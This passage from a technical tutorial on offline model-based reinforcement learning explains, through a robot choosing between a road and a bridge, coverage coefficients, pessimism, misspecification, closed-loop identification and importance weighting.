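For a dynamics model P, a convenient choice of g is the squared variation distance between P and P* at each state-action pair. The model with p = 0.3 is off by 0.25 on the bridge, a squared error of 0.0625, and has no error on the road. Because the bridge makes up 1% of the log, the model's average squared error on the log is 0.01 × 0.0625 = 0.000625. The squared error on the bridge is exactly 100 times this average, so the inequality holds with equality in this example.

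This transfer inequality works in two directions. If a tester somehow knew that a model's average squared error on the log was below 0.0001, its squared error on the bridge would have to be below 0.01, so its failure probability there would be off by less than 0.1. Conversely, a model whose failure probability is off by 0.25 on the bridge must have an average squared error of at least 0.000625 on the log. If the coefficient is finite, an error in the avoided region always adds something to the average error on the log. The addition can be very small, though, because the log rarely covers that region. In the earlier test, it took about 1,400 logged trips to collect 14 crossings.

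The maximum ratio can make coverage look worse than it is. Jiang and Xie also describe another coefficient, the average of (d/ρ)² under ρ, which never exceeds C∞. Suppose a policy uses the bridge on 10% of its trips, and 1% of the logged trips still use it. The largest ratio is 10, but the average squared ratio is only 0.01 × 10² + 0.99 × 0.91², or about 1.8. The smaller number is enough to bound the policy's average error, because an error on the bridge affects only a tenth of its trips. To bound the error on the bridge itself, one still needs the ratio for trips that cross it, which is 100.

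### How structure lets road data test the bridge

C∞ allows for any error whatever. Uehara and Sun define a coefficient that allows only for errors that some model in the agent's class M could make:

C† = the largest value, over P in M, of (average squared error of P under d) / (average squared error of P under ρ),

with error again meaning variation distance from P*. The transfer inequality bounds each of these ratios by C∞, so C† can't be larger than C∞. If M contains every possible table of transition probabilities, the two are equal. Ni and colleagues have a Bayesian version that compares averages over the posterior, so a model with a terrible ratio but little posterior probability has less influence.

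C† is smaller when models in the class that are wrong in one place must also be wrong in another. Suppose every model in the robot's class that is off by 0.25 on the bridge is also off by 0.05 on the road, because both predictions depend on the same estimate of the robot's grip. The average squared error on the log is then 0.01 × 0.0625 + 0.99 × 0.0025 = 0.0031, and the ratio falls from 100 to about 20. Most of the evidence about the bridge now comes from the road trips.

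In one common type of model, the kernelized nonlinear regulator, the next state is W·φ(s, a) plus Gaussian noise. Here φ is a known list of features of the state and action, and W is an unknown matrix of weights. Coverage then depends on whether the log contains the relevant combinations of features, and the individual states matter less. Let Σ_d and Σ_ρ be the averages of φφᵀ under d and under ρ. The relative condition number is the largest value of

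(xᵀ Σ_d x) / (xᵀ Σ_ρ x)

over all directions x. Uehara and Sun show that C† is at most this number times the number of features.

For example, suppose a gust pushes the robot sideways by w times its exposure to the wind, which is 1 on the road and 3 on the bridge. If the log contains only road trips, C∞ for the policy of crossing is infinite, but the relative condition number is 3²/1² = 9. A model whose w is wrong by 10 centimetres makes errors of 10 centimetres on the road and 30 on the bridge. Enough road data will expose the error in w, even though the log contains no crossings.

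Another kind of structure is a state made up of variables that each depend on only a few others. Suppose every trip under the policy of interest carries a heavy load in high wind. Half the trips in the log were made with light loads in high wind and half with heavy loads in calm weather. The log contains no trips with heavy loads in high wind, so C∞ is infinite. But if drift depends only on the wind and battery use depends only on the load, half the logged trips provide data on drift in high wind and the other half on battery use with heavy loads. Uehara and Sun's coefficient for such factored models is the largest ratio for any single variable's inputs, which here is 1/0.5 = 2.

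All of this depends on the model class, which may be wrong. Suppose the bridge deck is slippery in a way that has no counterpart on the road. The correct model then needs a second feature, which is 0 on the road and 1 on the bridge. Because this feature is always 0 in a road log, the relative condition number jumps from 9 to infinity. The log can't show whether the feature is needed, because models with and without it make the same predictions on the road. Likewise, if wind pushes a heavily loaded robot harder than a light one, a log with no heavy loads in high wind contains no evidence of it. A finite coefficient based on structure is therefore only as trustworthy as the reasons for believing in that structure, which must come from outside the log, for instance from physics.

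### Two mismatches in one bound

An agent usually wants a good policy, and accurate predictions matter to it only as a means to that. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how a model's errors on a log affect the policy that a planner derives from it. Their analysis doesn't require the true dynamics to be in the model class. Batch, the simple method they analyse, fits a model to a log, finds a good policy π̂ in that model and runs it in the real world. They measure costs, so lower is better. For any rival policy π′,

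cost of π̂ ≤ cost of π′ + ε_plan + ½ × (c(π̂) + c(π′)) × H × ε_log.

Here ε_plan is how much worse π̂ is than π′ inside the model, which is at most zero if the planner is perfect. The term ε_log is the model's average error on the log, measured as the sum of absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance. The term c(π) is the concentrability coefficient C∞ for policy π. The factor H converts one-step errors into errors in total cost, and equals γ times the range of possible costs, divided by (1 − γ)².

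There are two coefficients because the planner can go wrong in two ways. It can choose a policy whose cost the model understates, or reject a policy whose cost the model overstates. Both can happen at the bridge, where the same argument works with H = 1 because the trip takes one step and costs are between 0 and 1. If the model puts p at 0.05 and the truth is 0.3, the robot crosses and earns 0.7 on average, 0.1 less than on the road. If the model puts p at 0.3 and the truth is 0.05, the robot takes the road and earns 0.15 less than it would on average by crossing. In both cases ε_log is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and the bound on the loss is ½ × (100 + 1.01) × 0.005, or about 0.25. The coefficient of 100 applies to the robot's own policy in the first case and to the rejected policy in the second.

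Ross and Bagnell prove that the bound holds with equality in some examples, so no general argument from the same quantities could improve it. They regard c(π′) as unavoidable, since nobody can expect to match a policy that spends its time where the log has little data. They see c(π̂) as the main weakness of Batch. A planner looks for policies that the model predicts will perform well, and where data are scarce the model may greatly overestimate performance, so the planner tends to pick policies with a large c(π̂). If the log comes from one existing policy, the new policy can be arbitrarily worse than the old one. Uniform coverage of all states and actions prevents this, but then the coefficients grow with the number of state-action pairs.

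DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, addresses this by continuing to collect data. In each round, half the new transitions come from a fixed exploration source, such as an expert, and half from running the current policy. The learner then refits the model to all the data so far and plans again. Because half of each round's data comes from the current policy, that policy's occupancy is never more than twice the data's frequencies, and c(π̂) drops out of the bound. If DAgger fails to find a good policy despite good planning and a good exploration source, no model in the class fits the combined data well, so the engineer learns that the class is inadequate. Batch, by contrast, can fail even when its model fits the log well.

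The researchers compared the methods on the helicopter simulator that Abbeel and Ng had used, which has 21 state variables and four controls. One task was to hover in strong noise, with or without a one-step delay in the controls. The delay made the linear models misspecified, because they used only the current state. The other task was to circle a point with the helicopter's nose towards the centre. The exploration data came from random points near the desired trajectory, an expert controller, or the same expert with noise added to its controls. They repeated each experiment 20 times.

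DAgger did better than Batch with every source and on every task. In each version of the hovering task, Batch learned to hover well from only one of the three sources, while DAgger eventually succeeded with all of them. DAgger also eventually hovered better than the expert. The noise pushed the helicopter far from the hover position, where the expert's linearised model was less accurate, and DAgger had fitted its model to the states its own policy reached. Abbeel and Ng's earlier method, which uses expert data only in the first round, improved for a while and then levelled off, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of further exploration.

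If a robot avoids the bridge, the half of the data from its own policy contains only more road trips. Any crossings must come from the exploration source, and DAgger's bound still includes c(π′).

### What pessimism removes and what it assumes

Pessimistic planning can remove c(π̂) without any new data. Write V(π) for the real value of a policy and L(π) for its worst value over the uncertainty set. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest L and π* the policy to compare it with. Then

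V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − L(π*)] + [L(π*) − L(π̂)] + [L(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ has the highest L. If the set contains the true dynamics, the last bracket is also at most zero, because the worst value over the set can't exceed the true value. The remaining term, V(π*) − L(π*), is the amount by which L underestimates the value of the comparison policy. It depends on how well the log covers π*, and the coverage of π̂ no longer matters.

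Uehara and Sun turn this into a guarantee. Their algorithm finds the model in M that gives the log the highest likelihood and keeps every model whose average squared distance from it on the log is below a threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every comparison policy at once,

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ constant × (1 − γ)⁻² × √( C† × ln(constant × |M|/δ) / n ),

where |M| is the number of models in the class and n is the number of logged transitions. With C† = 100, a log needs 100 times as many transitions to give the same bound as one with C† = 1.

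The proof first shows that the selection keeps the true dynamics P*. If P* is in M, the most likely model is close to P* on the log, so P* lies within the threshold. The proof then shows that every other model kept is also close to P* on the log, and uses C† to extend this to the places π* visits. It uses the assumption that P* is in M twice, first in the guarantee for the most likely model and again in the claim that L(π̂) is no higher than V(π̂).

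Without that assumption, the guarantee can fail in two ways. In the earlier case, M contains only values of p up to 0.1, and the true value is 0.5. Even with plenty of crossings in the log, the best-fitting value is close to 0.1, so the last bracket in the formula above approaches 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and pessimism no longer protects the robot from its own choice of policy.

In the original example, M runs from 0.3 to 0.5 and the truth is 0.05, so with enough data the surviving models concentrate near p = 0.3. The worst case for the bridge rises only to about 0.7, and the robot stays on the road however many of the driver's crossings it studies. The algorithm also gives no warning. It keeps the models close to the best-fitting one, including the best-fitting one itself, so the set is never empty. The same is true of Uehara and Sun's second version, which keeps models whose likelihood is within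 a margin of the best.

The transfer inequality still holds here. For C† it follows from the definition, model by model, and for C∞ it follows from arithmetic that applies to any model. P* appears in both, but neither requires it to be in M. Every value of p from 0.3 to 0.5 is off by at least 0.25 on the bridge, so each of these models has an average squared error of at least 0.000625 on a log with 1% crossings. The log therefore contains evidence against the whole class. Uehara and Sun's algorithm does not detect it because it only compares members of the class with one another, but the exact test described earlier can.

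There is even less reason to assume that the set of models in a working system contains the real dynamics. According to *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026), a practical algorithm for Uehara and Sun's framework "remains to be explored". Many systems use a handful of neural networks that differ only in their random starting weights. In *Model Generation with Provable Coverability for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jia, Yin and colleagues (2022) point out that nothing guarantees how closely any of these networks approximates the real dynamics. They instead train the models to fit the log while pushing them towards different predictions about which states various test policies would reach, so the models differ more where the data leave room for disagreement. Their guarantee for the resulting policy still requires one of the models to be close to the real dynamics.

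### Why nobody can read the coefficient off the log

The coefficients describe what a log can reveal, but a tester can't calculate them from the log alone. C† is harder to calculate because its definition compares each model with P*, which the tester is trying to learn about. C∞ avoids that comparison but still requires d, the places the policy would visit in the real world. This is obvious for a one-step choice such as crossing the bridge, but for longer tasks it depends on the unknown dynamics. If a depot lies beyond the bridge, a robot that tries to cross would reach it 95% of the time, but a model with p = 0.5 predicts 50%. Using that model to calculate d would understate the need for data from the depot by almost half. Uehara and Sun's results for models with unknown features pose a further difficulty because they define coverage with the true features, which the learner doesn't know.

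If a place never appears in a log, the log also can't show that the logging policy ever goes there, even rarely. If none of 1,400 trips includes a crossing, the 95% upper confidence limit on the frequency of crossing is about 0.21%. The coefficient for the policy of crossing is then at least about 470, and it may be infinite.

The tester can calculate some useful quantities without knowing P*. The simplest is the number of visits to each state-action pair. With a list of features, the tester can also calculate Σ_ρ from the logged states and actions and look for directions with little or no variation. Jiang and Xie note that if the features have bounded length, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_ρ limits the coefficient for every policy. When each state-action pair has its own feature, this eigenvalue is the frequency of the least-visited pair. On the two-route map it is 0.01, and its inverse is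 100. This check can be far too strict, because a pair that no sensible policy would visit can make the eigenvalue tiny. For a single action with features φ, φᵀ Σ_ρ⁻¹ φ is more informative. In the wind example with a single feature, it equals 9 for the bridge, and the tester can calculate it without any crossings.

If they use the right features, these checks show whether the log contains relevant data. Relevant data can still fail to expose an error, because a logging policy that reacts to conditions can hide the error even in states it visits often.

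In *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Local Misspecification*, Dong, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2023) use a form of the simulation lemma that averages the model's errors over the places the policy would visit in the candidate model, which they can find by running that model. They estimate ρ from logged data. But the lemma also involves the policy's real value function, which is unknown, so they take the largest discrepancy over a list of possible value functions. Wherever the ratio of the two frequencies exceeds a cut-off, they ignore the data and subtract the largest possible loss. With a cut-off of 50, their method would ignore all the driver's crossings, since the ratio on the bridge is 100. Raising the cut-off enough to include the crossings would make the estimate noisier.

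### When every model in the class is wrong

A model class that doesn't contain the true dynamics may still contain a model that is nearly right everywhere. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, proved that ordinary least squares can fail to find such a model even with unlimited data.

Their construction carries over to the bridge example almost unchanged. Suppose the class contains two models that predict the chance of getting through. Model A is off by 0.025 everywhere, and model B is exact on the road but off by slightly less than 0.25 on the bridge. With 1% of the log on the bridge, A has an average squared error of 0.000625 and B has slightly less, so least squares selects B as the log grows. But B's squared error on the bridge is almost 0.0625, nearly a hundred times A's. In general,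 if the best model in the class is within ε of the truth everywhere, the squared error of the fitted model under another policy can reach C∞ × ε². Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification.

Their solution compares two models only where their predictions differ by more than a threshold of about 3ε. A and B differ by only 0.025 on the road, so the comparison leaves it out, and B's small advantage came from there. On the bridge they differ by more than 0.2, and A fits better. With a large class of models, the method picks the one whose worst result against any other model is best. The chosen model's squared error approaches at most 17ε², whatever the value of C∞, although the amount of data needed still grows with C∞. The method doesn't seem practical to compute for large classes, but a tester can still apply the idea easily by finding where another model's predictions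 differ strongly from the current model's, and comparing the two there before averaging over the whole log.

This solution has limits that matter for a cautious agent. It requires a model that is nearly right everywhere, since one that is nearly right only on average over the log may have all its error on the bridge. It also requires a finite density ratio. When a log covers a policy only through shared features of a value function, some amplification is unavoidable, as shown by earlier lower bounds that Amortila and colleagues cite. So if the assumed structure is slightly wrong, evidence about the bridge from road trips alone is weaker than evidence from actual crossings, even when the two coefficients are equal.

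Other recent work draws similar distinctions. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that guarantees which assume a correct class can fail catastrophically when the class is even mildly misspecified. *Infinitesimal Operator World Models* (2025), which studies offline learning in continuous time, gives a bound with a separate term for the gap between the class and the true optimal value function. More data reduces the estimation error but not that gap.

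Uehara and Sun need only a class of dynamics models that contains the true one and a log that covers the comparison policy. The equivalent conditions are not enough for methods that learn value functions directly. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proved that such a method may need an impractical number of transitions even when its class of value functions contains the right one and the density ratios are bounded. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024) showed that logs of whole trajectories, rather than separate transitions, avoid this problem if every policy's value function is linear in known features. This is one reason to keep a log as complete trips. If only the value function of the policy under evaluation is linear, an earlier lower bound still applies, and the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

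Sometimes no single model is accurate everywhere, but different models are accurate in different places. Dong and colleagues give an example in which the agent first chooses one of A rooms and then one of A buttons, and each room has a different correct button. Every model in their class treats all the rooms alike. A method that fits one model first and plans afterwards can do no better than guessing, so it loses at least (A − 1)/A of the best possible value, or 90% with ten rooms, even if the log covers every button in every room. Their method chooses a policy and a model together. For each policy it needs only a model that is accurate along that policy's path, and such a model exists for every room.

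On a one-dimensional control problem where each candidate model was right about only part of the state space, the method chose the best policy, while an earlier method that guards against errors everywhere chose a worse one. The method also had the highest average return on four of five standard datasets for simulated robots, but the results varied widely across the five random seeds.

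## How a single logging policy can hide an error in places it visits

A driver can cover every part of the bridge and still produce a log that doesn't reveal a large model error there. This happens if the driver always takes the same action in a given state, because we then can't tell from the log whether the state or the action caused what came next. Since the log contains only one action in each state, even the model-based coefficient C† is infinite in the example below.

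Control engineers studied this problem in the 1970s as closed-loop identification. "Identification" means estimating a dynamics model from data, and the loop is closed when a controller sets the inputs in response to the measured outputs. In an open-loop experiment, the engineer chooses the inputs freely. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) points out that safety or production needs often rule out switching the controller off, so engineers had to learn what they could from closed-loop data.

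### A model with the steering reversed

Their simplest example is the system

y(t) + a·y(t−1) = b·u(t−1) + noise, with the control u(t) = g·y(t).

On the bridge, y is the vehicle's distance to the right of the centre line, u is the steering (positive to the right), and the noise is a series of gusts. Suppose the true values are a = −0.9 and b = 0.5, and the driver steers against any displacement with g = −1. The expected next position is then 0.9·y − 0.5·y = 0.4·y.

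A false model with a = −0.1 and b = −0.5, in which steering left moves the vehicle right, predicts −0.1·y + 0.5·y for this driver, which is also 0.4·y. The two models therefore give every possible log from this driver the same probability. So does every model with parameters a + γg and b + γ, where γ is any number, including one in which steering has no effect. Knowing the driver's rule doesn't help distinguish these models, because their predictions already take it into account.

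| Model | a | b | Prediction for g = −1 | Prediction for g = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4·y | 0.65·y |
| Steering has no effect | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4·y | 0.4·y |
| Steering reversed | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.4·y | 0.15·y |

The error matters as soon as a robot uses the model to improve on the driver. The best response is u = −1.8·y, which brings the expected next position to zero. The reversed model instead gives u = −0.2·y, which actually leaves the expected next position at 0.8·y. A robot that steered this way would have a position variance about 2.8 times that of the gusts, compared with 1.2 times for the driver.

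A pessimistic robot that keeps both models in its uncertainty set avoids this mistake but doesn't improve on the driver. At g = −1 both models predict 0.4·y, and any other linear response does worse under one of them, so the plan with the best worst case is to copy the driver exactly. As with the road and the bridge, the robot's own trips never rule out the false model, but here the unexplored option is a different way of steering in a place it already visits.

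### Switching between controllers

The models' predictions differ for a second driver who steers less sharply, with g = −0.5. The true model predicts 0.65·y and the false one predicts 0.15·y. The first driver's log gives the equation −a − b = 0.4, and the second driver's log gives −a − 0.5·b = 0.65. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.5·b = 0.25, so b = 0.5 and a = −0.9.

This takes very little data. If the gusts are normally distributed, the true model's log-likelihood lead over the reversed model grows by about 0.22 per step on average, so it reaches ln 20, the threshold of the likelihood-ratio test described earlier, after about 14 steps. Data from the first driver alone would not produce any lead, however many steps were logged.

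A theorem that Ljung and others published in 1974, and that Gustavsson and colleagues restate in a more general form, gives the number of controllers needed. Suppose the system is linear with constant parameters, and r different linear controllers each run for a fixed share of the time, with no other signal added to the inputs. A suitable choice of controllers can then identify everything that an open-loop experiment would, if and only if

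r ≥ 1 + (number of inputs)/(number of outputs).

With one input and one output, as in the steering example, two controllers are enough. A machine with two inputs and one measured output needs three. The theorem assumes a delay of at least one step somewhere in the loop and a model class that contains the true system. It also places a condition on how the controllers differ, which the two drivers meet if their values of g differ.

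### Why the log can't confirm that it was informative

Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković (2009), in *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems*, show that a single controller, if complex enough, can make an experiment informative without switching or added signal. They call an experiment informative for a set of models if no two models in the set make the same predictions on the data it generates. They also consider the identifiability standard of the 1970s unnecessarily demanding, since it required success with every model class that contained the truth, whereas an engineer works with one chosen class.

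For example, if the driver reacts one step late, the steering term depends on y(t−2), while the vehicle's own motion still depends on y(t−1). Fitting the log then gives two separate coefficients, 0.9 and −0.5, from which a and b can be calculated.

However, this works only if the vehicle's own motion doesn't depend on y(t−2). If the model class allows such a dependence, as it should for a vehicle that sways, then a model with reversed steering (b = −0.5) and a coefficient of −1 on y(t−2) fits the slow driver's log exactly as well as the true model. We can't tell from the data which class is right, because both contain a model that predicts it perfectly.

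Gustavsson and colleagues make the general point that a linear controller without noise satisfies its own equation, such as u − g·y = 0, at every logged step, so adding any multiple of that equation to a model leaves its predictions on the log unchanged. To know whether an experiment could identify the system, the engineer needs to know the system's order (how many past steps matter), which no test on the same data can determine. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) likewise concludes that identifiability in a closed loop depends on prior knowledge of the process and the controller, and on which inputs the engineer can vary.

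A tester can still catch the most obvious cases by checking whether the logged state exactly determines the logged action. This check flags the first driver's log. It flags the slow driver's log only if the tester counts the previous position as part of the state, because the current position alone doesn't determine the action.

### Randomised actions

The other remedy is to add a random part v to the action, so that u = g·y + v. According to the same theorem, one controller is then enough, whatever its feedback rule, if there are as many independent random signals as inputs and they reach all the inputs. The signals must also be "persistently exciting", which roughly means that they keep varying enough to reveal the dynamics.

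*A Two-stage Identification Method for Switched Linear Systems* (2024) formally defines this condition for a sequence of vectors x. There must be positive numbers c₁ and c₂ such that, in every window of a fixed length, the average of x·xᵀ lies between c₁ and c₂ times the identity matrix. The lower bound means that x varies in every direction in every window. The first driver's data fails this condition. Its x = (y, u) always lies on the line u = −y, so the average is zero in the direction (1, 1), which is also the direction of the reversed model's error.

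A small random part in the steering is enough if the log is long. Suppose the gusts have a standard deviation of 1 and the random steering has a standard deviation of 0.1. The true and reversed predictions differ by v, so the log-likelihood lead reaches ln 20 after about 600 steps on average, and the random steering raises the variance of the vehicle's position by only 0.25%. If the random steering has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead, the lead takes about 24 steps to reach ln 20, but the variance rises by 6%. The total extra disturbance is about the same in both cases, so the choice of standard deviation depends on whether many small deviations are safer than a few large ones. In a simulated robot experiment in *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025), raising the standard deviation of the random input from 10 to 50 made the robot stray visibly further from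 its intended path.

Feedback can even improve such an experiment. Gustavsson and colleagues proved for a simple system that, when the output's variance must stay below a limit, the most accurate experiments use feedback. The controller keeps the output as steady as possible, and an added random signal raises the variance to the limit. Switching between two controllers, each for half the time, is equally accurate.

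They also describe two tests on a fully loaded supertanker. In one, the rudder commands didn't depend on the ship's heading. In the other, a simple controller held the course while an added disturbance moved the rudder. The two tests produced models comparable in content and accuracy, although the second test lasted 59 minutes rather than 78 and the heading varied only a quarter as much.

### The ball experiment

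Most reinforcement-learning research on model errors focused on keeping the agent away from poorly covered regions. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022) wrote that researchers had rarely discussed how to learn a model that avoids this kind of error. They illustrated the error with a ball whose height changes from y to y + a plus noise, where a is the push a policy gives it. The logging policy keeps the ball near a height of 62.5 by choosing a push of about (62.5 − y)/15.

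In such a log, the height y is about 62.5 − 15a, where a is the push, so the correct prediction y + a is close to 62.5 − 14a. A model trained in the usual way, by fitting recorded transitions, learned the second relation. When the researchers held the height fixed and varied the push, the model predicted that pushing the ball up would move it down. Its error was small on the log it was trained on but much larger on logs from policies with target heights far from the original policy's.

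The ball's log was more informative than the first driver's because the policy added a little randomness to each push. The two formulas differ by 15 times that random part. If the paper's noise figures, 0.05 for the push and 2 for the ball, are standard deviations, comparing the formulas directly would reach the ln 20 threshold after about 43 transitions on average. If they are variances, it would take fewer. Ordinary training seems to have missed evidence that even a short log would contain.

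The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose is to train on

min over models P of ( max over policies π of the average over the log of (d/ρ) × loss ),

where d is the occupancy of π. The inner maximisation looks for the policy under which the model predicts worst, and the outer minimisation fits the model to the log as reweighted for that policy. Rare transitions, such as those where the push happened to differ from its usual value, can then count for much more than their share of the log.

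An idealised version of the method had real logs from many other policies, trained in each round on the log with the largest error, and predicted well for all of them. The practical version, GALILEO, has only the original log, so it approximates the weights using a pair of classifiers, like those in the bus study, that compare the model's transitions with the real ones. It gives real transitions more weight where the model's predictions look unrealistic. GALILEO's error on the original log was slightly higher than with ordinary training, but its error on the other logs was about as low as the idealised version's.

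In synthetic tests where the logging policy added random noise of varying size, almost all the other methods predicted reversed responses when the noise was smallest, while GALILEO got the direction right every time. But on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, none of the learned models led to a reasonable policy. The objective also assumes that the logging policy gives every action some probability in every state. The first driver violates this assumption, and no weighting of the logged transitions can distinguish the true model from the reversed one, because both have the same loss on every transition.

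The same reversal occurred on a food-delivery platform. Human experts set higher allowances for couriers when couriers were scarce, so high allowances coincided with low supply in the log. A conventionally trained model predicted that paying more would reduce supply, and a planner using it would have cancelled the allowances. GALILEO predicted an increase, and data from randomised trials supported its ranking of the effects. When the platform tried a policy planned with GALILEO's model in six cities, supply was 0.14 to 1.63 percentage points higher than under the experts' policy.

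### The same error in recent world models

Recent world models show a related error, responding too little to the action. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of model on standard robot tasks and tested them on new goals in the same environments. Every state and action in the tests was familiar by itself, but many of the combinations were rare in the training data. In one training task, an agent pushes a block to a target, so when the agent is far from the block, it almost always moves towards it. A model trained on this task did poorly when the new goal was to avoid the block.

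The researchers also held the state fixed, replaced the action and measured how much the prediction changed. It changed less where the expert's behaviour was most constrained. That would fit a model that has partly learned what usually happens next and partly ignores the action, like the "no effect" model in the table. Low sensitivity alone doesn't prove an error, since some actions have little effect.

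A simulator can supply the missing comparison by restarting from the same state with a different action. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) did this for another world model and found that its predictions changed too little, even when the two actions led to clearly visible differences. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves a corresponding limit for an agent's own experience by constructing worlds that look the same over arbitrarily many episodes but differ in the share of the agent's lost reward that is due to its world model. The model can be exact for everything the agent does, with all the uncertainty in actions the agent has never tried.

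Paired runs can also serve as training data. Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, train a model on synchronised runs with different actions, so that random events common to both runs cancel and the effect of the action remains. On the bridge, two vehicles would go through identical gusts with different steering. A simulator can produce both trips, but an ordinary log records only one.

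### How far the linear results carry over

The number of controllers in the 1974 theorem depends on linearity. In the steering example, two drivers are enough because the response to steering is a straight line, and two points determine a line. Suppose instead that the model class allows an extra term

c·(u + y)·(u + 0.5·y).

The first factor is zero whenever the first driver is steering, and the second is zero whenever the second driver is. Their logs are therefore equally probable for every value of c, although c affects the outcome of any other steering response. If the outcome may be quadratic in u, three drivers are needed, and if it may be any curve, no finite number of drivers with fixed responses is enough.

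Nonlinear systems can also behave differently in different places. If the vehicle's response is linear, small corrections near the centre line show how it will respond near the edge, but they don't if the tyres slip during sharp turns. The results of Nam and colleagues are consistent with this. When they gave models the true physical state instead of images, planning for new goals worked about as well or better in tasks where the agent moved freely. In tasks that involved contact with objects, planning got worse, and prediction errors often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand. In free movement a model can learn the effects of state and action separately and combine them, but during contact the effect of an action depends on the exact arrangement of the objects.

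The theory is weaker for nonlinear systems. In *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026) note that most definitions and analyses of persistent excitation concern linear systems. They add random inputs to a controller to help explore a useful range of states, but do not prove that the inputs identify the system.

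Their work deals with a second effect of feedback. When a controller reacts to a noisy sensor, its actions depend on the sensor's errors, which biases many standard estimators. To avoid this, they first estimate how the output responds to the added random signal, which is independent of the sensor noise, and then use the known controller to work out the system's own dynamics. In the linear case, the estimate converges to the true dynamics under standard conditions, including sufficient excitation. In the nonlinear case, a bias remains that is roughly proportional to the square of the noise.

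Stronger results exist for certain kinds of nonlinear systems. *Controlled Excitation for Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Saturated Outputs* (2026) covers systems whose sensors level off at high values, and gives explicit inputs that identify an unknown matrix from a single open-loop experiment. Such a guarantee requires knowing the form of the equations in advance.

### What to ask of a collection of logs

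A useful first check on a collection of logs is to predict the logged action from the logged state and see how much variation is left over. In the linear steering example, the standard error of b is approximately

(standard deviation of the gusts) / (standard deviation of the leftover steering × √n),

where n is the number of steps. For the first driver nothing is left over, so b stays undetermined even after a million steps. If a hundred steps come half from each driver, the leftover steering has a standard deviation of about 0.3 and the standard error of b is about 0.34. The reversed model's b is 1.0 away from the true value, so this is usually enough to reject it.

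A tester collecting more data should therefore look for people or policies that respond differently to the same conditions, and check that their actions differ in the states that matter. Drivers who usually steer differently may all steer sharply inwards at the edge of the deck, for example. If the response may be nonlinear, the logged actions should also span the range that the new policy would use. If a robot's planned response is −1.8·y, logs from drivers with g = −1 and g = −0.5 require extrapolation, while a log from a driver with g close to −1.8 would test the plan directly.

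## Reweighting a log and the variance it costs

Testing a model's prediction for the bridge needs no weights, because the driver's habits don't change the chance that a given crossing fails. Weights are for estimating the model's average error over the places another policy visits. An engineer may also want them when fitting a model that is too simple to be right everywhere, so that it is right where the robot will go.

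### Which models need a weighted fit

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied fitting a model with each observation's log-likelihood multiplied by a weight. If the model is misspecified and the sample is very large, the best weight is the importance weight d/ρ, which is how often an input occurs in the target population divided by how often it occurs in the data. Equal weights are best when the model is correctly specified. With samples of moderate size, the best choice lies between the two.

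Suppose the robot's model has a single failure probability for all trips. No road trips fail, 5% of bridge trips fail, and 1% of the logged trips use the bridge. An unweighted fit gives 0.0005, which is far too low for a robot about to cross. A fit weighted for a policy that always crosses gives 0.05. If the model instead has a separate probability for each route, both fits set the bridge's failure probability to the observed failure rate of the crossings, because every crossing has the same weight and the weight cancels.

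The general reason, given by Tian (2024) in *Lecture 3*, is that the true model's expected log-likelihood at any input exceeds another model's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is never negative. The true model therefore scores best under any weighting of the inputs, and the weights affect only the noise.

That effect can be large. In the earlier wind example, gusts push the robot sideways in proportion to its exposure, which is 1 on the road and 3 on the bridge. If this model is correct, unweighted least squares learns about the wind from every trip. A fit weighted for the bridge drops the road trips, and its estimate has 12 times the variance. (The average squared exposure in the log is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 9 = 1.08, and the crossings contribute only 0.09 of it.)

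Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that, for a wide range of correctly specified models and a large enough log, no method improves on the unweighted fit's worst-case error by more than a constant factor, even if the weights are unbounded. In certain misspecified cases, the weighted fit is optimal in the same sense. They also argue that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified, which would make weights mostly unnecessary. A tester who doubts the model can't rely on that argument, because it assumes the model is approximately well specified, which is what the test is meant to check.

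### What a weighted log is worth

Let g be a score for one transition, such as 1 if the trip failed and 0 otherwise, and let w = d/ρ. As in the derivation of the transfer inequality,

average of g under d = average of w·g under ρ,

so the tester can estimate the left-hand side from n logged transitions as (1/n) × the sum of w·g. This works only if ρ is positive wherever d is.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, note that the weights have an average of 1 under ρ and a variance of E[w²] − 1. (E[w²] is the average squared ratio from the discussion of coverage, so it can't exceed C∞.) If g is pure noise with variance σ² everywhere, each term w·g has variance σ²·E[w²], and the weighted average has variance σ²·E[w²]/n. An unweighted average of

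n / E[w²]

samples would be equally noisy. This number is the effective sample size.

For a policy that always crosses, w is 100 on the 1% of logged trips that use the bridge and 0 on the rest, so E[w²] = 0.01 × 100² = 100. A log of 1,400 trips therefore has an effective sample size of 1,400 / 100 = 14, which is the average number of crossings in a log that size. The weighted estimate uses only those crossings, and weighting can't add to the information they contain about the bridge.

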